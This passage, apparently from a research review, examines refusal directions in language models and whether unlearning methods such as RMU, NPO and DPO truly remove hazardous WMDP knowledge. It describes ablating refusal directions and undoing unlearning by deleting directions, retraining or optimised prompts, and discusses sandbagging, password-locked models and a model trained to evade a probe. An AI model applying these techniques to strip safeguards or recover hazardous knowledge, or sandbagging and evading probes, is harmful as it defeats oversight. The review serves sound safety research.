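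A direction found by optimisation might work through a hidden pathway that no real input uses. Wollschläger and colleagues checked one of theirs and found that some text inputs can also lower the activation's component along it. Optimisation also reduced the side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference of means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating an optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the optimised directions reduced the drop in score by an average of 40%. Some improvement was expected, since the training penalised changes on harmless prompts, but it still shows that part of the damage was avoidable and came from other information mixed into the difference of means.

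Models can also refuse because someone has told them to. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compares safety refusals with refusals that follow an instruction to turn down every request. In both models tested, one direction was enough to control safety refusals, but ablating it had little effect on the instructed ones. Even five directions calculated from general refusals did not control them reliably. Ablating these directions had little effect in Llama 3.1 8B, while ablating three or five of them in Qwen 2.5 3B made the replies less coherent. Ablating more directions removes more of what the later layers use, so it can disrupt the model generally instead of changing only whether it refuses.

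### How refusal training shapes the geometry

The number of refusal directions may partly reflect how developers write their training examples. Many refusals begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Training pushes the last-layer activation along w − w̄, where w is the output vector for the refusal's first token and w̄ is the average output vector weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal starts with the same token, w is the same for all of them, so the pushes for very different requests can point in similar directions.

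*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) tested this idea in OLMo 2 1B. It measured how concentrated a set of vectors is by its stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values of the matrix they form, divided by the largest squared singular value. Stable rank is 1 if all the vectors lie along one line, and rises as they spread over more directions. For the first tokens of the training refusals, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token. If 80% of the refusals begin with "I", it is 1.25, and if 16 first tokens are equally common, it is 16. In the model, the differences between the activations for individual harmful prompts and the average activation for harmless prompts had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3, even with 60 prompts.

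Labunets then trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1 to 16 different openings, and compared the copies at the point where each refused about 60% of the time. With more varied openings, the stable rank was higher and ablating a single direction changed fewer refusals. This suggests that refusal appears simple partly because the training data is repetitive. But Labunets tested only one small model and did not try ablating several directions together. Labunets also doesn't regard varied openings as a complete defence.

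Refusal training seems to build on a distinction between harmful and harmless requests that models have already learned. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal directions from four chat models and compared them with activations in the corresponding base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse. The cosine similarity was already high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones. In OLMo 2, Labunets found that the base model rarely refused and that ablation had almost no effect, while the first version trained on example conversations had a working refusal direction. Training may therefore connect an existing representation of harmful requests to refusal.

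There is other evidence that recognising harm is separate from refusing. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in the open model GPT-OSS. *Minionese* (2026) describes an earlier causal experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which models could still represent a request as harmful after their refusal had been suppressed. The difference of means may combine both directions, since harmful prompts differ from harmless ones both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them. Arditi and colleagues accordingly use "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and leave open whether it represents refusal, harm or danger.

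### What refusal edits show about knowledge

In the terms used for unlearning, refusal suppresses a model's output without removing the knowledge behind it. Arditi and colleagues calculated each refusal direction from instructions, without using any harmful answers. A single vector averaged over instructions on many subjects can't supply the facts for a particular reply, so any correct information the model gives after ablation must come from its weights or the prompt.

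Adding a refusal direction doesn't always work by suppressing the answer. A vector in that direction with the length of r makes the model write a refusal, but a much longer vector can disrupt later computation whatever its direction. RMU-style training with a refusal direction lowered WMDP accuracy about as much as training with a random one, and WMDP gives the model no chance to refuse. Knowing that an edit uses a refusal direction is therefore not enough to tell whether it suppressed an answer or disabled the computation behind it.

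A model's willingness to answer also doesn't show that it knows the answer. Arditi and colleagues report a case where an ablated Gemma 7B agreed to a request for instructions to make a weapon, but a safety classifier rated its reply as harmless. To find out how much knowledge a refusal was hiding, researchers have to check whether the answers are correct, not just count how often the model complies.

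## Is the supposedly removed knowledge still in the weights?

The unlearning methods that researchers have tested most closely leave much of the supposedly removed knowledge in the weights. RMU is the clearest case. Łucki and colleagues deleted one direction from the model's activations at each layer, which restored all the accuracy that RMU had taken away on the WMDP biology questions. Restored accuracy is convincing evidence only if the test didn't teach the model the answers, and some recovery tests may have done so.

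### Where a recovered answer can come from

A recovered answer must come either from the weights that unlearning left behind or from something the researchers added during the test. Let Y be the answers, W the weights after unlearning, D whatever the test adds, and R the model after the test. Then

I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; W) + I(Y; D | W)

where I is mutual information, as before. The last term is what D reveals about the answers to someone who already has W. If R answers well and this term is close to zero, the information must have been in W. A failed test proves much less, because another test might have succeeded.

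Recovery tests differ mainly in how large the last term could be:

| Change to the unlearned model | What it could add about the answers |
|---|---|
| Rounding the weights, or sampling several answers | Nothing, though more tries mean more lucky guesses |
| Deleting a few directions from the activations | Very little, because every question gets the same deletion |
| Training on text from outside the forget set | Few facts, but perhaps practice with the test's format |
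| Training on other forgotten facts | Patterns that the questions share |
| Training on related public text | Background from which the model could infer some answers |
| Optimising a prompt on test questions, or training on the forget set | Possibly the answers themselves |

### Deleting directions

Łucki and colleagues compared the RMU version of Zephyr with two versions they trained themselves on multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from the WMDP papers. They trained one with negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that makes forget-set answers less likely than in the original model and pushes less hard as their probability falls. They trained the other with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard safety-training method, which here taught the model to prefer refusing over answering correctly. Including DPO let them check whether unlearning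 achieves anything that ordinary refusal training does not.

The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery attempt | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| One direction deleted per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Selected weights set to zero | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Training on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
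| Training on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

The DPO model scored close to chance even though the test only compares the probabilities of four letters. Training it to refuse had evidently disrupted its choice of letter too, so a low score on this test doesn't show whether a model has unlearned the knowledge or only learned to refuse.

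Deleting directions closed the whole gap for RMU, but only 62% of it for DPO and 45% for NPO. RMU is easy to undo this way because its loss pushes the activations for every hazardous text towards the same vector at one layer, while NPO and DPO have no such vector. Deleting a direction at only one layer of the NPO and DPO models never raised accuracy above about 38%, which suggests that the training had spread its effect over many layers.

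Some of the difference also comes from damage done by the deletion. Deleting directions lowered the NPO model's MMLU accuracy from 52.1% to 45.6%, while the RMU model's stayed at about 57%. In the cybersecurity version of the NPO model, deleting a direction at every layer brought both MMLU and WMDP scores down to about chance. Deleting one only at layer 15 left MMLU accuracy at 55.4% and raised the WMDP score from 32.7% to 35.0%, compared with 42.6% for the original model. A low WMDP score after deletion can therefore mean that the deletion broke the model, even if the knowledge was still in the weights.

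Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deeper unlearning in NPO because it resisted most of their tests better than RMU or DPO did. But training on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored accuracy in all three models. NPO's changes seem harder to undo with a simple edit, but that doesn't show that NPO removed the knowledge.

### The part of RMU's effect that one direction did not undo

Arditi and Chughtai used a single direction per subject, which left part of RMU's effect in place. They called this part deep. The full recovery by Łucki and colleagues suggests that it was also distortion. However, they calculated their directions using the original model's activations, so the directions could instead have brought in information from that model.

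The higher accuracy seems to depend on the original model. The experiment reached 64.9% with the original model's activations. When the team calculated the directions from the RMU model alone, by comparing its activations on hazardous questions with those on Wikipedia text or MMLU questions, accuracy reached only 52.5% and 54.6% respectively, about what a single direction achieves.

However, directions calculated without the original model are worse. The difference between the model's activations on a biology question and on a Wikipedia article includes ordinary differences in subject and style, which the model needs, as well as RMU's distortion. Deleting these directions lowered MMLU accuracy to between 52% and 54%, whereas deleting those calculated with the original model left it at 56.8%. Even access to the original model doesn't guarantee full recovery, since Arditi and Chughtai also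 used its activations and recovered only part of the knowledge.

Deleting the direction at layer 7 alone raised accuracy to 56.7%, well short of the full recovery from deleting it at layers 5, 6 and 7 together. A simpler explanation for this gap is that RMU's distortion starts at layer 5, so layers 6 and 7 compute their updates from distorted activations. Deleting the direction only after layer 7 probably leaves the errors in those updates in place.

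Retraining provides separate evidence that the knowledge is still in the weights. Training the RMU model on 1,000 retain-set examples restored its accuracy without using the original model, so the original can't have supplied the missing knowledge. A useful further control would be to delete directions in a model that never learned the biology and check that its score stays low.

### Training on text that doesn't contain the answers

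The retain set in these retraining experiments was a collection of general biology papers that excluded the hazardous subjects. Retraining on ten of them closed 92% of the RMU model's accuracy gap and lowered MMLU accuracy by less than two percentage points. Ten papers on other subjects can't contain the answers to hundreds of specialised questions, so the retraining may instead have stopped the model from distorting its activations on biology text.

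The comparison between methods is harder to interpret because the NPO and DPO models also practised the format of the test. Łucki and colleagues retrained them on multiple-choice questions made from the retain set, but retrained the RMU model on ordinary text.

The test by Deeb and Roger, described earlier, limits what retraining can teach by using independent facts. Each of their five sets had 157 questions, so the model retrained on 628 and then answered the other 157. They applied this test to Llama 3 8B after three unlearning methods:

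- RMU
- gradient difference, which makes forget-set text less likely and retain-set text more likely
- training on incorrect answers

The experiments used facts the model had learned during pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, several categories of MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Unlearning used plain sentences containing the facts, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions.

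They report a recovery rate, which is the accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining divided by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, this rate was above 88% for every method. The comparison with the retrained original matters because retraining might improve any model's accuracy on the test.

A recovery rate of 88% overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model that guesses also gets some questions right. Suppose the original model scores 60% after retraining. The unlearned model then scores 52.8%, but guessing alone would score 25%, a recovery rate of 42%. The unlearned model has recovered 27.8 of the 35 points above chance, or about 79%. This is still far more than one would expect if unlearning had removed the facts.

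The knowledge also survived stronger unlearning. In their main results, Deeb and Roger allow unlearning to lower the model's accuracy on knowledge it should keep by at most 5%. In a separate test on the dates of events, they made RMU so strong that this accuracy fell to 25%, and retraining still brought the forgotten dates back to a high level.

They also checked that the test can find knowledge they knew to be hidden. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays while keeping others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten and was 82% on the others. The layers that had learned the birthdays hadn't changed, so the information was still there. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays brought accuracy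 on the rest back to 83%.

The test would be less reliable if a method hid each fact in its own way, because retraining on four sets helps recover the fifth only if undoing the change for some facts also undoes it for others. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a method that hid different facts in different layers might pass their test without removing anything.

The researchers also taught the birthdays in the ordinary way, by training the whole model on them. Most of the lost accuracy still came back after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% after the other two methods, which guessing could mostly explain. Facts from a brief final round of training may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Many unlearning experiments use invented facts, which researchers have to teach the model first, so success in those experiments may not carry over to what a model learned about viruses in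 pretraining.

### Benign relearning

An ordinary user who fine-tunes a model on harmless text might accidentally restore unlearned knowledge. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, call this benign relearning. They used several methods to unlearn hazardous knowledge in Zephyr and Llama 3 8B, then trained the models on general public information related to 15 WMDP questions, making sure it didn't contain direct answers to the test questions.

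The test used 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 rated each written answer from 1 to 10. In one set of experiments on Zephyr, the average rating was 5.92 before unlearning and between 1.00 and 1.67 after unlearning with each of three methods. Training on the related text raised it to between 5.08 and 5.20. Since the model had to write its answers, it had recovered more than the ability to choose a letter. But the ratings reflect GPT-4's assessment of answer quality, and this training could improve a vague answer without restoring the specific fact.

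A smaller experiment avoids this problem. Hu and colleagues made Llama 2 7B memorise lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly. They then made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, and retrained it on the same lists cut off just after "Anthony", so that this text never showed which name came next. When the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, the retrained model produced it in 100% of tests. The figure was 97% for five appearances, 23% for three and 0% for one. Unlearning had made both names less likely but left much of the link between them in place, and stronger links were easier to restore.

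Related text worked much better than unrelated text in this experiment. Lists of female names brought the pair back in 20% of tests, and gibberish in 9%. This suggests that a shared subject drives relearning, and a later benchmark from some of the same researchers supported this view.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in that benchmark. Its sets of related and unrelated text differed in size, so the models trained for more steps on some than on others. When the researchers allowed the same number of steps for every set and took the best score along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, mock-Latin filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

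They then compared the effects of subject and sentence form, using TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a standard set of questions about 200 invented authors. They trained the models to forget the full names of ten authors. One retraining set asked other questions about those authors, and its text included their names. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. This second set restored the forgotten names more often under all three unlearning methods tested. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the text to be forgotten less likely, retraining on questions about the same authors restored no names, while retraining on questions in the same form restored names after a few updates.

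The likely reason is that nearly every answer in the forget set began with the same phrase. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that unlearning suppressed this shared phrase much more than the names that followed it. Retraining on other answers with the same opening made the phrase likely again, and the model produced the names again too. This would also explain why Deeb and Roger's test is so effective, since it retrains the model on questions in the same form as the ones used to test it.

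Rewording the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning prevented this kind of recovery. The names may have been gone, or it may be that only this way of restoring them no longer worked. The names were also invented, so the model learned them late, and facts learned late may be easier to remove.

### Does the finding hold for newer methods?

LUNAR, which steers a model towards saying it doesn't know, resisted several recovery attempts in its developers' tests. But LUNAR aims to add a constant vector, so there was reason to expect that someone could undo it. In a small experiment, a researcher used LUNAR to make Llama 2 7B forget the details of invented contracts. The model then answered about 5% of the questions correctly on a single try, and about 30% at least once in 16 tries. Nearly all of LUNAR's change to the weights lay along one direction, and deleting that direction restored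 every answer. Deleting a direction estimated without the original model restored 45% of the answers.

The researcher also rewarded the LUNAR model for replies that resembled the correct answers, and its accuracy on a single try rose from 5% to 60%. This is weaker evidence that the facts had remained in the weights, because each reward gives the model some information about the correct answer, whereas deleting a single direction can't supply the details of many different contracts.

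Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, recovered facts without retraining the unlearned model or calculating anything from the forgotten facts. They taught Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B the facts about TOFU's invented authors, then used DPO to make the models say they didn't know the answers to questions about 1% of them. They made a separate copy of each model unlearn different authors and measured the average change in its activations. Subtracting this change from the first unlearned model's activations brought back about 50% of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma.

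The direction came from questions about other authors, so it couldn't contain the forgotten facts. Random vectors of the same size had a much smaller and less consistent effect, so the recovery probably depended on the direction of the edit and not just its size. However, Xiang and colleagues tuned the strength of the edit on the same questions they used to measure recovery, so the two figures are upper limits. They saw the same pattern with gradient ascent and NPO.

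Asking a question in another language can also reveal knowledge that remains. In one experiment, a Qwen model learned a set of facts in English and scored 93 out of 100 on English questions. Researchers then made it unlearn some of the facts in Chinese. Its score on those facts fell from 14 to about 6 in Chinese, but by only about 7 points in English. Someone who tested the model only in Chinese might conclude that it had forgotten most of what it knew.

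Questions that combine several facts can have a similar effect. A model may fail to name someone's country of citizenship but correctly name the continent that country is on. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six unlearning methods, including RMU, on direct questions and on these multi-hop questions. They then tried three ways of recovering the answers without supplying facts: sampling several replies, rounding the weights to lower precision, and repeating key words from the question.

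Rounding works when unlearning has changed each weight only slightly. For example, if a weight moved from 0.52 to 0.54 and rounding keeps one decimal place, both values become 0.5. The rounded model is then close to a rounded copy of the original. RMU made each model fail questions it could previously answer. The table shows how many of those questions the model answered correctly again under each test, with direct questions first and multi-hop questions second.

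| Model | Sampling | Rounding | Repeating key words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.5% / 76.3% | 59.2% / 76.3% | 59.2% / 59.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 32.1% / 35.2% | 27.6% / 28.7% | 35.5% / 23.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33.7% / 42.1% | 17.9% / 19.4% | 28.9% / 38.8% |

Multi-hop answers were recovered more often than direct ones in eight of the nine comparisons. Qian and colleagues suggest that unlearning suppresses direct recall but leaves the connections between facts mostly intact. However, guessing could account for some of the difference. There are few continents and many countries, so a model that samples several replies is more likely to guess the right continent than the right country. Testing a model that had never learned the facts would show how much guessing contributes.

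The high recovery rates for Llama may also be misleading because RMU barely worked on that model, reducing the number of correct direct answers by only 22%. The rates cover only the questions RMU affected, and a small change may have been enough to switch the model between right and wrong answers on those questions. A low recovery rate can also be misleading. With a newer method called PALU, no test recovered more than 12.9% of the answers in Llama, but the model also lost about half of its score on a test of general reasoning.

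These experiments extend the finding beyond RMU and to models of up to 32 billion parameters. They don't support a single estimate of how much knowledge survives, because they use different facts and scores. Shankar and colleagues say the lack of a common standard generally makes it hard to compare unlearning methods.

### Could the tests have taught the answers?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that some recovery tests put new information into the model. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, although it had never seen any facts about them. The questions must share patterns that help a model guess. If an unlearned model improved this way, a researcher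 could mistake the improvement for recovered knowledge.

They make a similar argument about the optimised text that Łucki and colleagues placed before each question. The text was 100 tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could carry about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Specifying one of four answers takes two bits, so specifying 55% of about 1,300 answers takes about 1,430 bits. In principle, the text could have encoded every answer the model got right.

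The text that Łucki and colleagues optimised has room for the answers, but that doesn't mean it contains them. They optimised it on only six questions, and the procedure would have needed some access to the answers to the other questions to encode them. It did compare the unlearned model's activations with the original model's, which could have leaked some information, but it's hard to see how activations on six questions could reveal hundreds of unrelated answers.

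Feng and colleagues also tested the idea directly. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then used this copy and seven of the questions to optimise a piece of text. Placing the text before each question raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that optimised text can inject knowledge. But some of these answers may already have been in the ordinary model's weights, and the text could have drawn them out. Either way, the experiment makes prompt optimisation an ambiguous test of whether knowledge has been removed.

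Their other objection is that the result depends on how researchers ask for the answer. With the optimised text, the RMU model chose the right letter for 53.9% of the questions but wrote the right answer for only 26.3%. After retraining, unlearned models regained roughly their original accuracy when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text. This gap was largest for NPO.

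This objection is more about whether the recovered knowledge is usable than whether it is present. A model can't reliably choose the right letter without some information about the answer, so success in one format is enough to show that the information is there, unless the model can choose well without knowing any biology. The NPO model's 45.1% after direction deletion is no better than the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got by always picking the longest option, and the DPO model's 50.7% is only slightly better. The RMU model's 64.7% is much harder to explain this way.

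Some of the recovery experiments largely escape the charge of teaching the answers:

- **Direction deletion after RMU.** It makes the same small change for every question and gives the model no practice with the test.
- **Retraining on the dates of events.** The facts are independent, and the length of an option can't give the answer away when all the options are years. The WMDP version is less secure, because retraining on hundreds of its questions could teach the model to prefer long options.
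- **The direction taken from other authors.** Xiang and colleagues calculated it without using the forgotten facts and scored written answers, so it also avoids the problems of multiple choice.

Deeb and Roger also measured how much a model could learn from their method. They took a model that had never seen the random birthdays and retrained it on four sets of them. Its best accuracy on the fifth set was 31.2%, which is close enough to chance that new learning can't account for a rise to 83%.

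Other experiments trained the model on forget-set examples, trained it on related articles, or rewarded correct answers. This training is more likely to have taught the model facts as well as restored access to them. That is a reason to rely on the 61.6% that the RMU model reached with retain-set text rather than the 62.4% it reached with forget-set text. Feng and colleagues cite the 62.4% as a result of training on retain-set examples, but Łucki and colleagues list it under forget-set examples.

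The evidence that RMU leaves knowledge in the weights is stronger than the evidence that a user could easily recover it in a useful form. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers by retraining it, but couldn't get it to complete sentences about the same material.

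## Can a probe tell disabled knowledge from removed knowledge?

A probe can show that an answer is present in a model's activations. If the probe finds nothing, the answer may be gone from the weights, or the model may have failed to retrieve it. For example, several probes find almost no trace of the answers in RMU models, yet deleting a few directions from the activations brings the answers back.

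The simplest of these probes is the logit lens. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an earlier layer's activation, which shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. Łucki and colleagues tried this on the WMDP biology questions, taking the highest-scoring letter from A to D at each layer as the model's answer. The table compares accuracy at the best layer with accuracy after they deleted one direction per layer.

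| Model | Logit lens, best layer | After deleting directions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr | 66.2% | not applicable |
| DPO | 48.2% | 50.7% |
| NPO | 38.6% | 45.1% |
| RMU | 31.8% | 64.7% |

They also give a figure of 56% for the DPO model's logit lens, which wouldn't change the order. They conclude that unlearning clears knowledge from the residual stream more effectively than safety training does. That may be true, but the RMU model had both the lowest logit lens accuracy and the highest recovery, so the logit lens is evidently a poor guide to how much knowledge remains in the weights.

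### Reading a concealed answer

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) introduces a more careful method, the Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR). It adapts a forensic technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one. PIR uses the correct answer to a multiple-choice question as the true detail and the wrong answers as the decoys.

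For each option j, PIR takes the activation x_j at the option's last token, at one chosen layer. It first calculates a direction w from questions that the model is known to answer correctly:

w = average over known questions of (x_correct − average x of the wrong options)

For a new question, PIR gives each option the score r_j = x_j · w and picks the option with the highest score. The questions used to calculate w are separate from those used for testing. Dingeto compares PIR's accuracy with its accuracy on questions the model doesn't know. This baseline is usually somewhat above chance.

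The direction w seems to affect the model's answers. When Dingeto added w to the activations of a wrong option in Gemma 2 9B, the model chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

The main tests used models that conceal knowledge. Some sandbag, or deliberately score below their ability. A password-locked model sandbags unless the prompt contains a password. The models in the first four rows below are versions of Gemma 2 9B.

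| Model | PIR accuracy | Accuracy on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to sandbag | 85% | 30% |
| Password-locked | 93% | about 30% |
| Circuit-broken | 90% | about 30% |
| RMU | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after RMU | 36% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after NPO | 38% | 35% |

Before unlearning, PIR's accuracy was 85% in both Gemma and Qwen. In Zephyr, it fell from 91% to 46% after RMU and to 51% after NPO, so some of the signal remained. Dingeto concludes that PIR separates a model that will not answer from one that cannot. The results support this, but a model that cannot answer may have had its knowledge either disabled or removed.

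### What counts as erasure?

Dingeto calls knowledge concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can restore the model's ability at inference time, without any change to its weights, and erased if none can. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can bring some erased knowledge back, so this definition of erasure includes disabling as well as removal.

Deleting directions is a borderline case. It happens at inference time and leaves the weights unchanged, so by the general criterion, the knowledge in the RMU version of Zephyr counts as concealed. If only prompts, passwords and triggers count, the same knowledge could qualify as erased, because deleting directions edits the activations instead.

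The narrower reading still has a problem. The optimised text that Łucki and colleagues placed before each question is a kind of prompt, and it restored much of the RMU model's accuracy. Unless the text itself supplied the answers, the model fails the test for erasure after all. A model's classification can therefore change when someone finds a better prompt, even if its weights stay the same.

### How intact knowledge could escape the probe

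PIR could fall to its level on unknown questions in an RMU model that still has the knowledge in its weights. The explanation below is an inference from experiments on different models, and nobody has established it directly.

The answer appears in the activations only after the early layers, and the middle layers seem to work out which option is correct. When Dingeto told Gemma 2 9B to answer wrongly, PIR's accuracy in the early layers matched its accuracy on unknown questions. It rose to 85% at layer 24 of 43, then fell again near the output. In Zephyr, the logit lens could read correct answers at layer 19, well after layer 7, the last layer that RMU retrains.

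The options come after the question, so RMU's push has usually begun by the time the model reaches them. The push weakens the content of the text in the activations, so the middle layers may fail to retrieve the fact or match it to an option. If so, the later activations don't mark the correct option and PIR can't find it, though the weights that normally retrieve the fact could be unchanged.

The added vector can't cause this result by itself. If RMU only added a constant vector at the layer where PIR takes its reading, accuracy wouldn't change. Every option's score would shift by the same amount, so scores of 4, 1, 1 and 0 might become 54, 51, 51 and 50, and the first option would still score highest. The direction w wouldn't change either, because it comes from differences between options.

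Something else must therefore have changed. The middle layers may have failed to compute the answer, the push may vary enough between options to hide the differences that matter, or the knowledge may be gone. The logit lens is different because it compares scores for four letters calculated from a single activation, so a constant vector can favour the same letter on every question.

Another experiment by Dingeto shows that a low reading doesn't require any loss of knowledge. Dingeto trained a model both to sandbag and to evade PIR. PIR's accuracy fell to its level on unknown questions, but the model still scored 0.71 on the capability test when given its trigger, so its knowledge was clearly available. Unlike RMU models, however, this model had learned to defeat the probe.

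Distortion explains another result at least as well as removal does. After RMU training on cybersecurity alone, PIR's accuracy fell from 91% to 68% on biology and from 76% to 51% on chemistry. The model may have lost facts that the training didn't target, or the push meant for cybersecurity text may have partly affected text on other technical subjects.

Dingeto checked the probe with a positive control, which scored 0.751 in the statistical analysis of the RMU result. The unlearned questions scored 0.300, slightly below the 0.339 for unknown questions. The control makes a faulty probe unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the middle layers had usable input on the unlearned questions.

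Researchers could test the explanation by deleting RMU's directions at layers 5, 6 and 7 of Zephyr while the model runs, then applying PIR at a middle layer. Accuracy should rise from 46% towards the original 91% if the knowledge was only disabled, and stay low if it was removed. They could calculate w from ordinary questions, since Dingeto found that a direction from one set of questions loses at most 0.05 in accuracy on another. To check that the deletion doesn't create the signal, they could delete random directions and repeat the test on a model that never learned the biology.

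The reverse experiment may be even simpler. Researchers could add RMU's vector to the original model's activations at layer 7 whenever the text is about biology. The original model's knowledge is intact, so if its PIR also fell to the unknown-question level, the same result in an RMU model couldn't be evidence of removal.

Circuit breaking also disturbs activations but left PIR at 90%, which any explanation has to account for. The disturbance may start after the model has computed the answer, or it may affect the reply more than the options in the question. Measuring how far the activations on the options moved at each layer would help distinguish these possibilities.

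### More flexible probes

PIR looks for one direction that is the same for every question. A more flexible probe might find information that PIR misses, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* reports such a result for RMU. The study trained a separate output matrix for each layer of an unlearned model to generate written answers from that layer's activations. It initialized each matrix from the model's own output matrix, trained it on 80% of the forget-set questions and answers, and tested it on the other 20%.

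A language model graded written answers to the WMDP biology questions from 1 to 4 for how much hazardous knowledge they revealed. Answers from the RMU model revealed more than those from the models trained with NPO or a simplified version of NPO, even though the RMU model had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy, at 31.2% compared with 42.5% and 41.6%. Earlier linear probes by Li and colleagues had found little of this knowledge in the RMU model's activations.

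Training on displaced activations helps this decoder because it can learn to ignore a constant vector. But its training data also includes the answers to most of the questions, so it could learn patterns that help it guess the rest, or general biology that earns partial credit. Training the same decoder on a model that was never trained on the hazardous material would show how much of the score comes from the decoder. Without that comparison, the result only suggests that RMU leaves the answers in the activations.

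*Do LLMs Really Forget?* also gives two bounds on how much information can leak from the last activation and from the output. Let S be the meaning of the answer, C the text so far, R the last activation and Z the next token. Suppose that the average position of R along some direction v depends on S, and call this average μ. Then, under the study's assumptions,

I(S; R) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

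Here τ² is the variance of random noise along v, and N(μ) is the entropy power of μ, which equals its variance if μ has a normal distribution. The number ε measures how unevenly a step along v changes the scores of different tokens. If a step raises every score by the same amount, the probabilities don't change and ε is zero.

For example, let μ be normal with variance 4, τ² be 1 and ε be 0.1. The activation then contains at least ½ ln 5 ≈ 0.80 nats of information about the answer, while the output contains at most 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 nats. Changing only the output matrix can lower ε, but it doesn't change the lower bound for the activation.

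The bounds describe an idealised model with noise along v that is independent of the text. An ordinary language model computes the same activation whenever it receives the same text. The lower bound also becomes zero when there are finitely many possible answers, as in a multiple-choice test.

A more basic limit is that both bounds describe activations and outputs, not weights. If RMU stops the middle layers from retrieving the answer, μ may no longer depend on the answer, which would make both bounds zero even if the fact is still in the weights. The theorem only explains how a model can suppress an answer it has already computed.

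Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, study hidden information in networks small enough to trace every feature. Each network compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. In the main experiments, features A and B point in opposite directions in the compressed layer. The researchers train the network to stop reconstructing B but keep reconstructing the other features.

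With the first set of weights kept fixed, the output for B became useless for detecting B (average AUROC 0.505). Restoring only that output's bias raised the AUROC to 0.815, because the bias had been keeping a useful signal below the output's activation threshold. Another edit made the output larger without recovering any knowledge. The output then responded more strongly when B was absent, and its AUROC was 0.159.

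When the first set of weights could change too, restoring the bias no longer had any effect. A linear probe of the compressed layer fell from 0.867 to 0.511, so it could no longer detect B. A probe made of many small decision trees fell from 0.931 to 0.722, so some information about B remained, but it was extremely faint. When Samanta and colleagues added noise equal to 10% of the layer's original typical size, this probe also fell to chance, at 0.502.

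Much of the weakening came from training the network to preserve the other features, because B interfered with them. Training only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B's own output, reduced the length of B's contribution from 0.2 to 0.0025. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way, but their result is a clear example of when it would be wrong to treat a linear probe's chance-level accuracy as evidence of complete removal.

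### Forecasting how easily knowledge returns

A measure that predicted how quickly retraining would restore the knowledge could be useful even if it didn't settle what is in the weights. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called J-Access. It builds on the Jacobian lens, which corrects for the logit lens's assumption that middle layers represent information along the same directions as the last layer. Unlearning may make that assumption less accurate.

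For each layer, the Jacobian lens estimates a matrix J that describes how a small change in that middle layer's activation affects the activation at a later layer, averaged over ordinary text. Multiplying an activation by J maps it into the later layer's activation space, and multiplying the result by the output matrix gives a score for each token.

Song and colleagues used it on TOFU's invented authors. They asked questions that implied an author without giving the name, and kept those where the model didn't produce the name. They then checked whether any part of the name ranked among the top ten tokens in a band of middle and late layers. If A is the share of questions where it did, the score is

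J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_retain-only) / (A_original − A_retain-only)

The retain-only model was never trained on the forgotten authors. A score of 0 means the name is no more accessible than in that model, and a score of 1 means it is as accessible as before unlearning. Across 398 models and eight unlearning methods, the median score was 0.69. The median was 0.88 for RMU and 0.00 for NPO.

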